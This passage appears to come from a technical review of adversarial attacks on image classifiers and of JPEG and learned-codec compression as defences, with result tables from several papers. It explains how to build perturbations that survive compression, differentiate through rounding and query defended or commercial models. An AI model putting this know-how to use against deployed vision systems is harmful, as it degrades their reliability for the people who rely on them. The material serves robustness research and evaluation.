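Lossy WebP is closer to JPEG, since it also halves the resolution of the colour channels, transforms small blocks and rounds the coefficients. But it first predicts each block from neighbouring blocks it has already compressed, then transforms and rounds only the difference from the prediction. In the survival formula, the coefficient of this difference replaces the image's own coefficient. If the prediction is accurate, the difference is near zero even at low frequencies, and rounding can erase a small change there. The perturbation also alters the neighbouring blocks and hence the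 prediction. Fine detail should still be more vulnerable than coarse patterns, but we can't infer by how much from the JPEG evidence.

JPEG 2000 uses a wavelet transform instead of block DCTs. Its rounding should also remove many faint fine-scale changes, and it has no 8×8 grid for an attacker to exploit. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which it was a somewhat better defence than JPEG.

The argument is weakest for learned codecs, which use neural networks to compress and reconstruct images. These also round numbers, but the numbers describe learned features that the network computes nonlinearly, so a perturbation no longer adds a separate $\Delta$ to each frequency. A codec trained to reproduce photographs from small files will probably discard much of their faint fine detail, which would favour coarser perturbations. However, *T-MLA* (2025) presents an attack on neural image compression,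 and a perturbation designed to attack the codec could change the reconstructed image much more than its size or frequency would suggest.

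## JPEG as a defence, and perturbations made to survive it

JPEG tends to erase faint, scattered changes to fine detail, so researchers tried to defend classifiers by compressing images first. The first tests, from 2016 to 2018, looked encouraging, but most used attackers who did not know about the compression. Attackers who account for it defeat ordinary JPEG almost completely, either by building the perturbation from coarse patterns or by exploiting JPEG's rounding.

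### Small perturbations and large ones

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, computed one-step FGSM perturbations on OverFeat, an early convolutional network, for every image in ImageNet's validation set. They saved the perturbed images as JPEGs at QF 75 and classified them again. The network was 58% accurate on clean images.

| Budget | Accuracy under attack | After JPEG | Frequencies where a typical change is under half a step |
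|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% | 64 of 64 |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% | 50 of 64 |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% | 39 of 64 |

Compression restored about 71% of the lost accuracy at the smallest budget but only 16% at the largest. The last column, calculated from the standard luminance table for a perturbation spread evenly over the 64 frequencies, suggests why. At the smallest budget, rounding removes a typical change wherever the image's own coefficient is near zero. Larger changes cross more rounding boundaries, and the coarse part that survives may be strong enough to fool the network by itself.

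JPEG's benefit as a defence depends on the structure of the changes it makes to an image, not just their size. Dziugaite and colleagues tested this by taking the pixel changes that compression had made at the smallest budget, shuffling their positions and adding them to the adversarial images. Accuracy fell from 23% to 7%.

### Retraining on compressed images

Compression also removes detail that a classifier needs. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, found that as compression increased, attack success generally fell at first and then rose again, possibly because JPEG's own artefacts confused the network. They therefore retrained the network on compressed images, which they called "vaccination". They made nine versions, for quality factors from 100 down to 20, had each version classify the image at all nine quality factors, and chose the label with the most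 votes.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, with FGSM budgets of about 5/255 and 20/255 respectively.

| Images | Original network | Nine retrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 29.0% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 27.4% | 82.7% |
| Traffic signs, clean | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Traffic signs, FGSM | 41.0% | 73.4% |
| Traffic signs, DeepFool | 68.2% | 91.7% |

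These gains are large, but the perturbations targeted the original network, so some of the improvement may come from imperfect transfer to the retrained ones. DeepFool is also easy to undo because its minimal perturbations leave the image just past the decision boundary, where a slight disturbance can move it back. On CIFAR-10, the steepest drop in DeepFool's success came from saving the images at QF 100, which rounds very little.

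*SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to ImageNet. SHIELD compresses each 8×8 block at a quality factor chosen at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80, and four retrained networks then classify the image by vote. The attacker had the weights of the original ResNet-50 but did not know about the defence. The table gives accuracy on 50,000 images, with FGSM and its iterative version limited to perturbations of 4/255.

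| Defence | Clean | DeepFool | FGSM | Iterative FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 9.8% | 18.4% | 7.5% |
| JPEG, QF 100 | 75.0% | 74.4% | 44.0% | 52.5% |
| JPEG, QF 50 | 72.3% | 71.9% | 50.5% | 61.5% |
| JPEG, QF 20 | 67.7% | 67.3% | 55.8% | 62.4% |
| SHIELD | 72.1% | 71.9% | 59.3% | 65.6% |

Accuracy under the iterative attack rose from 7.5% to 52.5% at QF 100, which is surprising given how little that setting rounds. Chroma subsampling might explain part of the gain, but the experiment also had an error. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019) reports that the evaluation code cropped each image to its centre, that the attacks had not allowed for this, and that the cropping contributed significantly to SHIELD's apparent robustness.

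### A quantisation table for classifiers

Early papers mostly credited JPEG's success as a defence to its removal of fine detail. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) gave this as the main reason both formats raised accuracy under FGSM and its iterative version. It also found that JPEG 2000's advantage over JPEG was clearest at high compression rates.

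Liu and colleagues saw JPEG's focus on removing fine detail as a weakness. They tested JPEG as a defence for a MobileNet, a small convolutional network, at four quality factors (QF). QF 50 defended best, but 62% of FGSM attacks still succeeded, and accuracy on clean images fell by about 8%. The perturbations covered all 64 block frequencies, so the standard quantization table left much of their coarse part in place. The table also discarded fine detail that the network used.

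They therefore designed a new table with a step of 20 for the 15 frequencies that vary most in ordinary images and a step of 30 for the other 49. Compared with the standard luminance table at QF 50, it rounds the lowest frequencies more coarsely and the highest ones much more finely. They tested six attacks, using 100 images for each, with the attacker unaware of the defence. Accuracy averaged 56% with the new table and 21% with JPEG at QF 90, and neither lowered clean accuracy by more than a percentage point.

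Compressing the image with the new table both before and after the attack raised the average to 91%. The defender must therefore process the image before the attacker does, for instance inside the camera. The method is also guaranteed to remove every change only when the perturbation is very small, below about 1.3 brightness levels per pixel for a quantization step of 20 and about 1.9 for a step of 30.

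Liu and colleagues then tested the new table on Inception-v3, without the earlier compression, against an attacker who knew the defence and computed each gradient on the compressed image.

| Defence | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 0% |
| JPEG, QF 75 | 74% | 0% |
| JPEG, QF 20 | 68% | 34% |
| JPEG, QF 10 | 61% | 45% |
| New table | 77% | 10% |
| New table, steps doubled | 76% | 42% |
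| New table, steps tripled | 74% | 60% |

Standard JPEG at QF 75 gave no protection. The tripled table did better than JPEG at QF 20 on both measures, and the two differ mainly in how much they round low and high frequencies. At QF 20, the luminance steps are about 25 to 40 at the lowest frequencies and as high as 255 at the highest, while the tripled table uses steps of 60 and 90. Its advantage suggests that much of what an informed attacker adds is at low frequencies, where standard JPEG uses small steps.

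The 60% figure is probably too favourable, because stronger attacks on compression now exist. The defence also lowered clean accuracy by 4 points, although the loss is given as about 1% in the paper's abstract.

### Computing a gradient through the rounding

Das and colleagues had considered JPEG's rounding an obstacle to attackers. JPEG decodes a coefficient $c$ as $q\,\mathrm{round}(c/q)$, where $q$ is the quantization step. This value stays constant over intervals of $c$ and jumps by $q$ between them. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so an attacker who differentiates through JPEG gets a zero gradient, which doesn't show how to change the image.

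In 2017, Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, replaced the rounding with a close approximation that has a usable slope. With $u = c/q$, it is

$$\mathrm{round}(u) + \left(u - \mathrm{round}(u)\right)^3.$$

The slope of the decoded coefficient is then $3r^2$, where $r$ is the distance from $u$ to the nearest whole number. It is largest near a rounding boundary, where a small change can move the coefficient to the next step. At QF 50, a low-frequency coefficient of 123 with a step of 10 has a slope of 0.27, while a high-frequency coefficient of 5 with a step of 99 has a slope of about 0.008. The approximation thus directs the attack towards changes likely to survive, most of which are at lower frequencies.

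Shin and Song attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows its accuracy after a ten-step untargeted attack with a budget of 3/255.

| Perturbation computed for | No compression | QF 75 | QF 50 | QF 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| No compression | 0.2% | 9.5% | 30.4% | 44.2% |
| QF 50 only | 23.3% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
| All four settings | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 10.6% |

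When the attacker ignored compression, JPEG at QF 25 preserved most of the accuracy. Computing the perturbation for all four settings at once removed most of that protection. The difference was greater in targeted attacks with a budget of 7/255, where the success rate at QF 25 rose from 0.1% to 69.1%.

The perturbations made only for QF 50 worked better on compressed images than on uncompressed ones. The network classified 0.6% of images correctly at QF 50, compared with 23.3% without compression. The perturbations evidently relied on the rounding to enlarge small changes rather than just surviving it, so they are sensitive to the exact step sizes. An attacker can therefore get past JPEG without using coarse patterns, but this method is less reliable when the quality factor is unknown. Shin and Song did not report the spectra of their perturbations, so we can't tell how far those made for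 all four settings moved towards low frequencies.

Their results also cast doubt on the SHIELD paper's results for plain JPEG. At QF 75, a perturbation made without accounting for compression left accuracy at 9.5%, whereas Das and colleagues reported 57.9% at QF 80 for a similar network and a slightly larger perturbation budget. The attack settings differed in other ways, but the cropping error may have inflated the results for plain JPEG as well as for SHIELD.

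The straight-through gradient is a simpler substitute for the missing slope. The attacker compresses the image exactly as JPEG does, but calculates the gradient as if the rounding had a slope of 1. The division by $q$ then cancels with the later multiplication by $q$, and the DCT and colour conversion cancel with their inverses. Apart from the effects of chroma subsampling and the limits on pixel values, the result is the model's gradient at the compressed image.

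A slope of 1 is right on average for coarse patterns but often wrong for fine detail, where the method gives full weight to changes that JPEG will erase. The method still helps the attacker because each step starts from the image the classifier will receive.

### Searching among low frequencies

An attacker who can query the defended system does not need a gradient. The boundary attack, for example, starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies. It tries random changes, keeps those that leave the label wrong, and gradually moves towards the original image. Guo and colleagues adapted this attack by drawing the random changes from low frequencies only.

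On an undefended ResNet-50, this reduced the median number of queries from 4,020 to 1,128. An attack counted as successful once the mean squared error fell below 0.001, a root-mean-square change of about 8 brightness levels. A second method, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, needed 12,444 queries instead of 22,389 for a targeted attack. After about 1,000 queries, the low-frequency boundary attack also changed the top label that Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, gave to an image.

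Restricting the search to low frequencies makes it more efficient, partly because random low-frequency noise is more likely to cause an error. At a given strength, noise confined to the lowest eighth of the frequencies along each axis was the most effective of the bands tested, and unrestricted noise was the least effective. Searching only that lowest eighth also leaves one sixty-fourth as many values to search.

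An attacker with full access to an undefended model does worse under this restriction. With the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimises perturbation size, the restricted perturbations still fooled ResNet-50 on every image, but their root-mean-square size was about 1.6 times that of unrestricted ones. When Guo and colleagues narrowed the band to the lowest thirty-second of frequencies along each axis, the success rate fell to 56%.

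Restricting the boundary attack to low frequencies helps it get past compression. Guo and colleagues defended a model by passing its inputs through either JPEG at quality factor 75 or a reduction to three bits per colour value. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either defence, probably because the defence erased most of each small random change and the model's outputs gave the search little information. The low-frequency version succeeded against both, with an average mean squared error of about 0.001 after 30,000 queries. It worked without prior information about which defence was present, but every query went through that defence, so the search could adapt to it. JPEG still made the attack slower than on the undefended model.

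This is the most direct evidence that confining a perturbation to low frequencies helps it survive compression, because the two searches differ mainly in the frequencies they sample. The comparison does not measure transfer, because the attacker queried the target model throughout.

### SHIELD against informed attackers

Das and colleagues described Shin and Song's results as preliminary and doubted that the attack would work against SHIELD's random compression. A year later, Cornelius and colleagues, who included most of SHIELD's authors, tested this. They used Shin and Song's approximation and averaged the networks' outputs over the four quality factors, so the attacker did not have to predict the random choices. They ran 20 steps of targeted PGD with a budget of 16/255 on 1,000 ImageNet images, without the accidental crop.

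| What the attacker had | SHIELD's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% |
| The architecture, but no knowledge of the defence | 38.1% |
| The defence's design and one substitute network | 30.3% |
| The defence's design and four substitute networks | 21.4% |
| The weights of one of SHIELD's four networks | 20.3% |
| Everything | 1.7% |

With full access, the attacker also got the label it chose on 64.3% of images. Training the four networks from scratch, instead of starting each from the same weights, reduced that rate to 48.9%, but accuracy was still only 2.2%.

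Knowing about the compression helped the attacker, even without SHIELD's weights. The substitute networks had also trained on compressed images, so this gain may come partly from better source models. Targeted attacks without the weights never produced the chosen label. SHIELD may therefore help when only a particular wrong answer would be harmful, although Cornelius and colleagues expected better attacks to improve on that result.

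### Recent tests

Newer work has moved from JPEG to learned codecs. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) argues that these codecs can remove small perturbations while keeping the image natural enough for a classifier. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found shortcomings in that paper's evaluation and ran a larger test on the ImageNet validation set. It used several attacks designed to defeat the defence and reported the most effective one for each codec. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy. Some codecs have a "realistic" version, which fills in plausible texture where the original detail was lost.

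| Codec | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ELIC | 16.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| CRDR, less realistic | 16.3% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| CRDR, realistic | 34.5% | 21.2% | 8.0% |
| MRIC, less realistic | 26.7% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
| MRIC, realistic | 39.0% | 21.1% | 6.4% |

JPEG gave nearly no protection in these tests, and a vision transformer's accuracy was below 1% even at a budget of 4/255. The realistic codecs preserved more accuracy. Räber and colleagues suggest that the texture these codecs invent obscures the perturbation, and that realistic images stay closer to the classifier's training data. They argue that blocked gradients do not explain the difference. But the classifiers still lost most of their accuracy at larger budgets, and longer attacks might lower it further, since the attacks used ten steps by default and MRIC was tested only against PGD.

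The most effective attacks used either the codec's own gradient or a network trained to imitate the codec. Both generally did better than straight-through gradient attacks, the kind that Liu and colleagues' table had partly withstood.

Compression gives no such protection if the attacker alters the image afterwards. If a photograph is compressed on upload and altered later, the perturbation reaches the classifier intact. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) found in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* that compressing first can even make the attack more effective. On CIFAR-100, an FGSM attack with a budget of 0.03 reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 23.4%, but to 8.5% when the images had already been saved as JPEGs. They argue that this happens because compression moves images closer to the decision boundary. Part of the gap may arise because compression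 also lowers accuracy on clean images.

### Protecting photographs

People can also add perturbations to their own photographs to protect themselves, and compression can weaken that protection. DreamBooth is a method for teaching an image generator a person's face from a few photographs. *MetaCloak-JPEG* aims to disrupt that training, and optimises its perturbations through JPEG with a straight-through gradient so that they will survive compression when the photographs are uploaded.

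The paper's evidence that this moves energy to low and middle frequencies is the Fourier spectrum of an example perturbation. It doesn't include a matching spectrum from the same method without the JPEG step. The proposed mechanism is also incomplete, because the straight-through gradient can't by itself favour the frequencies that survive compression. The paper's description of its JPEG layer includes no chroma subsampling, so the gradient gives every frequency equal weight. A shift could still arise indirectly, because the method evaluates the generator on compressed images. The paper leaves testing the gradient's contribution to future work.

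The results come from four face images, with perturbations limited to a budget of 8/255. A survival score, which compares the perturbation's direction and length before and after compression, rose from about 35% to 91.3%. The score includes a square root, and without it the figures would be about 12% and 83%.

The paper's other survival figures are hard to reconcile. It states that JPEG removes 60–80% of the protective signal from earlier methods, but also that 56.5% of high-frequency energy survives at QF 50, and that only 15–20% survives at the highest frequencies. These figures may refer to different bands or measures.

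The paper measures protection by the generator's error in denoising the images, a proxy for its ability to learn the face. This error was higher than with PhotoGuard, an older protection method, at all nine JPEG quality factors (QF), by 0.125 on average. The paper's text describes the gains as largest under heavy compression, but in its results the largest gain is at QF 100, the lightest compression (0.212), and the smallest is at QF 60 (0.016). For unprotected images, the error ranged from 0.12 to 0.24 with no clear trend, so the average gain is about as large as that variation.

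*MetaCloak-JPEG* also claims to be the first work to make perturbations robust to JPEG by passing gradients through the compression, but Shin and Song did this in 2017, and Das and colleagues described the straight-through version in 2018. The newer contribution is applying the technique to protecting photographs. To show that it works in practice, researchers would need to train DreamBooth on many protected photographs after real uploads, which can resize images as well as compress them.

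### Why tests need informed attackers

JPEG offers some protection against an attacker who computes a perturbation on a model without JPEG compression and never adapts it, especially if the perturbation is barely large enough to change the label. Testing with such an attacker measures only how easily compression disrupts that particular perturbation. Other perturbations within the same budget usually fool a system defended by ordinary JPEG.

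Keeping the defence secret is unlikely to help for long. Cornelius and colleagues point out that there are few enough known defences for an attacker to try them all. A sound evaluation therefore attacks the codec and classifier together as one model. It should also cover a range of quality factors, since a perturbation made for one can fail at another, and include low-frequency query attacks in case the gradients are misleading. Cornelius and colleagues note that even then, the measured accuracy is only an upper bound on robustness, because a stronger attack could reduce it.

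## Why the middle frequencies matter

The lowest frequencies survive JPEG compression best, but a perturbation built only from them is usually weak. There are few low frequencies to work with, ordinary models resist the very lowest, and people notice them more easily than fine detail. Middle frequencies survive less well, but they give an attacker more patterns to combine and are harder to see. An attacker who expects compression therefore often does best by combining low and middle frequencies.

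### How much room each band offers

Each of the 64 coefficients in a JPEG block has a horizontal wave number $u$ and a vertical wave number $v$, both from 0 to 7. Here, the low band is the 6 coefficients with $u+v$ of 2 or less, the middle band is the 22 with $u+v$ from 3 to 6, and the other 36 lie above that. On a 224-pixel image, a purely horizontal wave in the middle band has 42 to 84 cycles. Bands defined on the whole image can be narrower. For example, Sharma and colleagues' strictest mask ($n = 32$) keeps about 1.1% of the coefficients of a 299-pixel image.

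The number of coefficients matters because an attack adds up many small effects. Suppose a model is equally sensitive to every block frequency, and the attacker knows which way to push each one. Dividing an ℓ2 budget of 1 equally among $N$ frequencies changes each by $1/\sqrt{N}$, so their combined effect is $\sqrt{N}$. If an average share $G_k$ of the change at frequency $k$ survives JPEG, the effect becomes

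$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{k=1}^{N} G_k.$$

The table below applies the earlier survival formula to the standard luminance quantization table. We assume the image's amplitudes are inversely proportional to frequency, with a spread of four steps at horizontal wave 1 and QF 50.

| Frequencies used | Number | No compression | QF 75 | QF 50 | QF 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
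| Middle | 22 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| High | 36 | 6.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Low and middle | 28 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| All | 64 | 8.0 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The low band loses almost nothing to compression, but the total change in it is small to begin with. At QF 50, about 61% of the change in the middle band survives on average, but that band still has more effect because it has nearly four times as many coefficients. Using both bands is more effective than using either alone, and about one and a half times as effective as spreading the budget over all 64 coefficients. Under heavy compression, adding the middle band gives almost no advantage.

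The white-box attack by Guo and colleagues likewise weakened when they narrowed its band to seven coefficients per side. That result doesn't isolate the effect of having so few coefficients, because ordinary models are also less sensitive to such coarse patterns.

### Patterns too coarse to matter

In the heat maps of Yin and colleagues, ordinary models largely resisted only the lowest-frequency waves. The two-band classifier suggests why, since it gives less weight to a band that varies more, and photographs vary most at the lowest frequencies. A wave with one or two cycles across the picture resembles a change in lighting, and lighting differs greatly between photographs of the same object.

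This resistance depends on the dataset. Models trained on SVHN's house numbers are most sensitive to low frequencies, so an attacker targeting these models would have less reason to avoid those frequencies.

### What people can see

Contrast sensitivity measures how faint a pattern can be before a person stops seeing it. It depends on frequency in cycles per degree of visual angle, so sensitivity to a given pattern changes with the size of the picture and the viewer's distance. For brightness patterns in good light, sensitivity typically peaks around 2 to 5 cycles per degree and falls off on both sides, very steeply towards fine detail.

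On an ordinary monitor at a typical viewing distance, one degree covers roughly 40 pixels, so wave 1 of a JPEG block has 2.5 cycles per degree, wave 2 has 5 and wave 7 has 17.5. The first row of the luminance table has its smallest steps, 11 and 10, at waves 1 and 2, and its largest, 61, at wave 7. Georgia Tech's *Defending AI with JPEG Compression* explains that JPEG rounds high frequencies more coarsely because they contribute less to what people perceive. A perturbation therefore survives best largely at the frequencies where people notice it most.

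At JPEG quality factor (QF) 50, the quantization steps range from 10 to 16 in the low band, 13 to 58 in the middle band, and 51 to 121 in the high band.

Two of the main papers on low-frequency attacks disagree about whether people can see the perturbations. Sharma and colleagues could see them at 16/255 when the mask kept 128 or fewer coefficients per side. Maiya and colleagues, who used 4/255 on the larger images, called them imperceptible.

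The fourfold difference in budget probably explains much of the disagreement. On a mid-grey background, a wave of ±16 levels changes pixel values by about 12.5%, and one of ±4 levels by about 3%. But on a plain background, people can detect contrasts below 1% at the frequencies the eye sees best, so a budget of 4/255 does not guarantee invisibility. A perturbation that size might be invisible in foliage but visible in a clear sky.

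A perturbation's visibility depends on its frequency as well as its budget. Sharma and colleagues judged perturbations without frequency restrictions imperceptible at 16/255, and even at 32/255. A low-pass perturbation with the same pixel limit puts all its contrast into patterns that people see relatively well. Maiya and colleagues' attack also takes the sign of the filtered gradient, which moves some of the energy to higher frequencies and may make the result less conspicuous. Both papers relied on example images, and those of Maiya and colleagues cover several budgets. Separating these explanations would require a test with viewers, using the same pictures and budgets.

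### Attacking the JPEG coefficients directly

Pixel budgets are a poor way to compare frequency bands if changes in some bands are easier to see than changes in others. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients* (Sielmann, 2023), a master's thesis from Hamburg, instead compared attacks by how much they changed the picture's appearance. *Adversarial perturbations straight on JPEG coefficients* (Sielmann and Stelldinger, 2024) is a peer-reviewed conference version of the thesis.

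The attack changes the coefficients stored in a JPEG file, not the pixels. Decoding a JPEG involves no rounding of coefficients, so the attacker can compute a gradient through the decoder without approximating the rounding step. Each coefficient $Y$ can change to $Y'$ within the limit

$$|Y' - Y| \le \varepsilon\,\lambda_k \max(|Y|, 1),$$

where $\lambda_k$ is a weight between 0 and 1 for frequency $k$. Larger coefficients can therefore change more. Sielmann compared weights that favoured low, medium or high frequencies, along with equal weights, in ten-step attacks. The main comparison changed only brightness, because colour changes were less efficient, especially against JPEG.

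The source was a ResNet and the target a DenseNet, with 10,000 test images from each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Sielmann gradually increased the budget and plotted the success rate against two measures of visible change: CIEDE2000, which measures colour differences between corresponding pixels, and LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal responses to the two pictures. When people chose which of two altered pictures looked closer to an original, an average of 76.3% picked the one LPIPS rated closer, compared with 69.7% for CIEDE2000.

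On CIFAR-10, the high-frequency weights gave the most success for a given visible change against an undefended target, followed by the medium weights. When the target first compressed its input with JPEG at quality factor (QF) 50, the medium weights did best on both measures. On ImageNet, the medium weights clearly beat the high-frequency ones even without compression, and JPEG at QF 50 gave almost no protection against attacks weighted towards medium or low frequencies.

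Sielmann reports these success rates as curves and gives LPIPS distances for twelve examples. Each example uses the smallest brightness perturbation that fooled the DenseNet after JPEG compression at QF 50. The medium-frequency weights gave the smallest distance in eight of the twelve. Their average distance was 0.58, compared with 0.69 for the low-frequency weights and 0.74 for the high-frequency ones. Twelve examples are too few to estimate the size of the advantage, but they agree with the curves.

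"Medium" has an unusual meaning in this study because the limits are relative to the coefficients. In an earlier experiment with absolute limits, the most successful weights were largest at the lowest frequencies and declined steadily towards the highest. Because low-frequency coefficients are large, the changes were proportionally largest in the middle frequencies. Sielmann based the medium weights on those proportions. In absolute terms, the medium attack therefore probably spreads its energy over both low and middle frequencies, much like the best option in the table above. The low-frequency weights concentrate the energy much more on the lowest few coefficients.

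The medium weights had an advantage because Sielmann derived them from an attack that had already worked well, while the hand-made alternatives came directly from JPEG's quantisation table.

Another experiment removed the lowest 1, 3 or 6 frequencies from the CIFAR-10 attack (the lowest six make up the low band defined above). This made the attack more efficient against the undefended network. Against the network with JPEG, whether removing them helped depended on which weights the attack used.

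The visibility results also need some caution. Changing low-frequency coefficients often made the 8×8 blocks visible, because neighbouring blocks shifted in different directions. A smooth low-frequency pattern across the whole image would not have these edges, so the study may overstate its visibility. On CIFAR-10, LPIPS rated low-frequency changes as less noticeable than CIEDE2000 did, but on ImageNet the difference seemed to reverse. LPIPS relies on a network trained on ImageNet, so it may share some of the blind spots of the classifiers under attack.

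The medium attack also compared well with Shin and Song's method, which computes gradients through an approximation of JPEG's rounding. When images were JPEG-compressed before reaching the target model, Shin and Song's method was more efficient for small perturbations, but the medium attack was generally more efficient for larger ones. The medium attack was much more efficient against the undefended target. It also took 72 seconds to attack the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 218 for the version of Shin and Song's method that covers several quality factors. An attacker can therefore get much of the benefit of modelling the compression by choosing suitable frequencies.

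### Aiming at one model's weakest frequency

An attacker might try to do better by finding the frequency a model is most sensitive to. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* for attackers who can query a model but see only its top label. Such an attack starts from an initial pattern and refines it with each query, so a better starting pattern saves queries.

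Researchers measured sensitivity by dividing 1,000 ImageNet images into blocks, adding random noise to one DCT frequency in every block, and recording the model's loss. They repeated this for each frequency and colour channel, scaling the noise to the maximum allowed pixel change. For ResNet-50, a vision transformer and an adversarially trained Wide ResNet, sensitivity declined unevenly from low to high frequencies, with no general peak in the middle.

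This is compatible with the finding that ordinary models resist the lowest frequencies, because the two tests use different patterns. Independent noise in the block averages gives each block its own brightness and creates sharp edges between blocks. On a 224-pixel image, only about 6% of this noise's energy is below 3.5 cycles along both axes, so a model can be sensitive to this noise and still resist a smooth wave across the whole image.

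Liu and colleagues then compared three starting patterns. The first used only the model's most sensitive frequency, the second followed its full sensitivity curve, and the third added noise to each frequency in proportion to how much that frequency varied in the clean image. The third pattern is "balanced" in the sense that it isn't fitted to any model, but it still favours low frequencies because photographs vary most at those frequencies.

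Compared with the balanced pattern, aiming at ResNet-50's peak raised the success rate on ResNet-50 by 8.5 percentage points after 50 queries and 5 points after 500. But a pattern that did not match the model lowered success on a vision transformer by 21 points. Following another model's full curve lowered success on the transformer less, by 8 and 5 points. A broad spread over frequencies is therefore safer when the attacker doesn't know the target's architecture. Because these attacks query the target throughout, the drops show how badly a choice of frequencies can transfer, not how often a finished perturbation transfers.

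The balanced pattern was also a much better starting point than Gaussian noise. On ResNet-50, it reached a wrong label at an average ℓ2 length of 28.9, compared with 49.4 for Gaussian noise. Liu and colleagues attribute this to closer alignment with the model's gradient, but their proof assumes that the noise and the gradient are positively correlated. Their average alignment must be zero, because the noise is as likely to take any pattern as its exact opposite. More plausibly, the balanced pattern puts more energy where the model is sensitive, so it has a larger effect in either direction.

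The proposed explanation for why the balanced pattern should work everywhere is that a model's sensitivity follows the variation in clean images. This explanation is also incomplete. In the brightness channel, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 for the transformer and 0.70 for the adversarially trained network, but only 0.03 for ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 correlations were above 0.9 for colour, but all three models were much less sensitive to colour than to brightness.

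### How the balance changes with the images

An attacker must balance how much of a perturbation survives, how sensitive the target is to it, how many patterns are available and how easily people can see it. On CIFAR-10, ordinary models are sensitive to fine detail, so high frequencies work best until compression removes them, after which middle frequencies work best. On ImageNet, low and middle frequencies work well even without compression. Frequencies just above the middle band also seem to matter there, since Maiya and colleagues attribute a sharp drop in robustness to adversarial training that largely ignored them.

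The middle mask's poor results in Sharma and colleagues' transfer tests don't contradict this, because at $n = 128$ the mask kept mostly finer patterns, roughly waves 5 and 6 of a JPEG block along at least one axis.

Image size changes which frequencies JPEG treats as low or high. A JPEG block covers a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 image, so wave $k$ has $2k$ cycles across the picture, compared with $14k$ at 224 pixels. Waves 3 to 6 therefore have only 6 to 12 cycles across a CIFAR-10 image. The image also has 16 blocks rather than 784, so rounding errors have less chance to average out, and it is harder to predict whether a perturbation will survive.

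Large photographs help the attacker if the classifier shrinks them after compression. In an 896-pixel image, wave $k$ has $56k$ cycles across the picture. A 224-pixel version can hold at most 112 cycles, so every pattern that still fits after shrinking lies in waves 0 to 2 along each axis, where the luminance steps at QF 50 are only 10 to 16. Patterns that JPEG would treat as fine detail in the small image are coarse in the large one, so much more of them survives. But they are also easier to see at full size. On the same monitor, 112 cycles across 896 pixels is about 5 cycles per degree, close to the peak of human contrast sensitivity.

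## How adversarial training changes the frequencies a model relies on

Adversarial training makes a model rely less on faint patterns, because an attacker can reverse them with a small change. In photographs, most faint patterns are fine detail, so the weaknesses that remain after training lie mostly at lower frequencies. On CIFAR-10, ordinary models rely more on high frequencies, and adversarial training reverses this. On ImageNet, ordinary models already rely more on coarser patterns, and adversarial training strengthens that tendency.

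### The two-band classifier under attack

In the two-band classifier, the low band has a class mean of 2 and a variance of 4, while the high band has a class mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.04. Ordinary training gives the low band a weight of 0.5 and the high band a weight of 5. Suppose an attacker can move every image by a distance of up to $\varepsilon$, and we want the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the moved images.

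Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that for normally distributed classes like these, no classifier of any kind does better than the best linear one. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, give its weights in a simple form. The attacker does most damage by shifting the two classes towards each other by a vector $z$, and the best classifier is the ordinary one for the shifted classes:

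$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu - z), \qquad z = \arg\min_{\lVert z\rVert \le \varepsilon}\, (\mu - z)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu - z).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the matrix of variances, and the expression on the right measures how easy it is to tell the shifted classes apart. For an ℓ2 budget, a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the limit on $z$, which gives $z = w/\lambda$. When the bands are independent, the weights are then

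$$w_k = \frac{\lambda\mu_k}{1+\lambda\sigma_k^2}.$$

Increasing the budget $\varepsilon$ lowers $\lambda$. For a tiny budget, $\lambda$ is huge and the weights are the ordinary ones, $\mu_k/\sigma_k^2$. For a very large budget, $\lambda$ approaches zero and the weights become proportional to $\mu_k$, so only the size of the class difference matters.

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | High-frequency share of the worst perturbation | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary classifier under the same attack |
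|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 91% | 87% | 86% |
| 0.2 | 72% | 87% | 83% | 76% |
| 0.44 | 19% | 85% | 79% | 44% |
| 1 | 4% | 85% | 69% | 2% |

As the budget approaches 2, the high-frequency share falls towards 1%. At a budget of 0.44, a classifier that ignored the high band would score 84% without an attack and 78% with one, so the best classifier barely uses that band.

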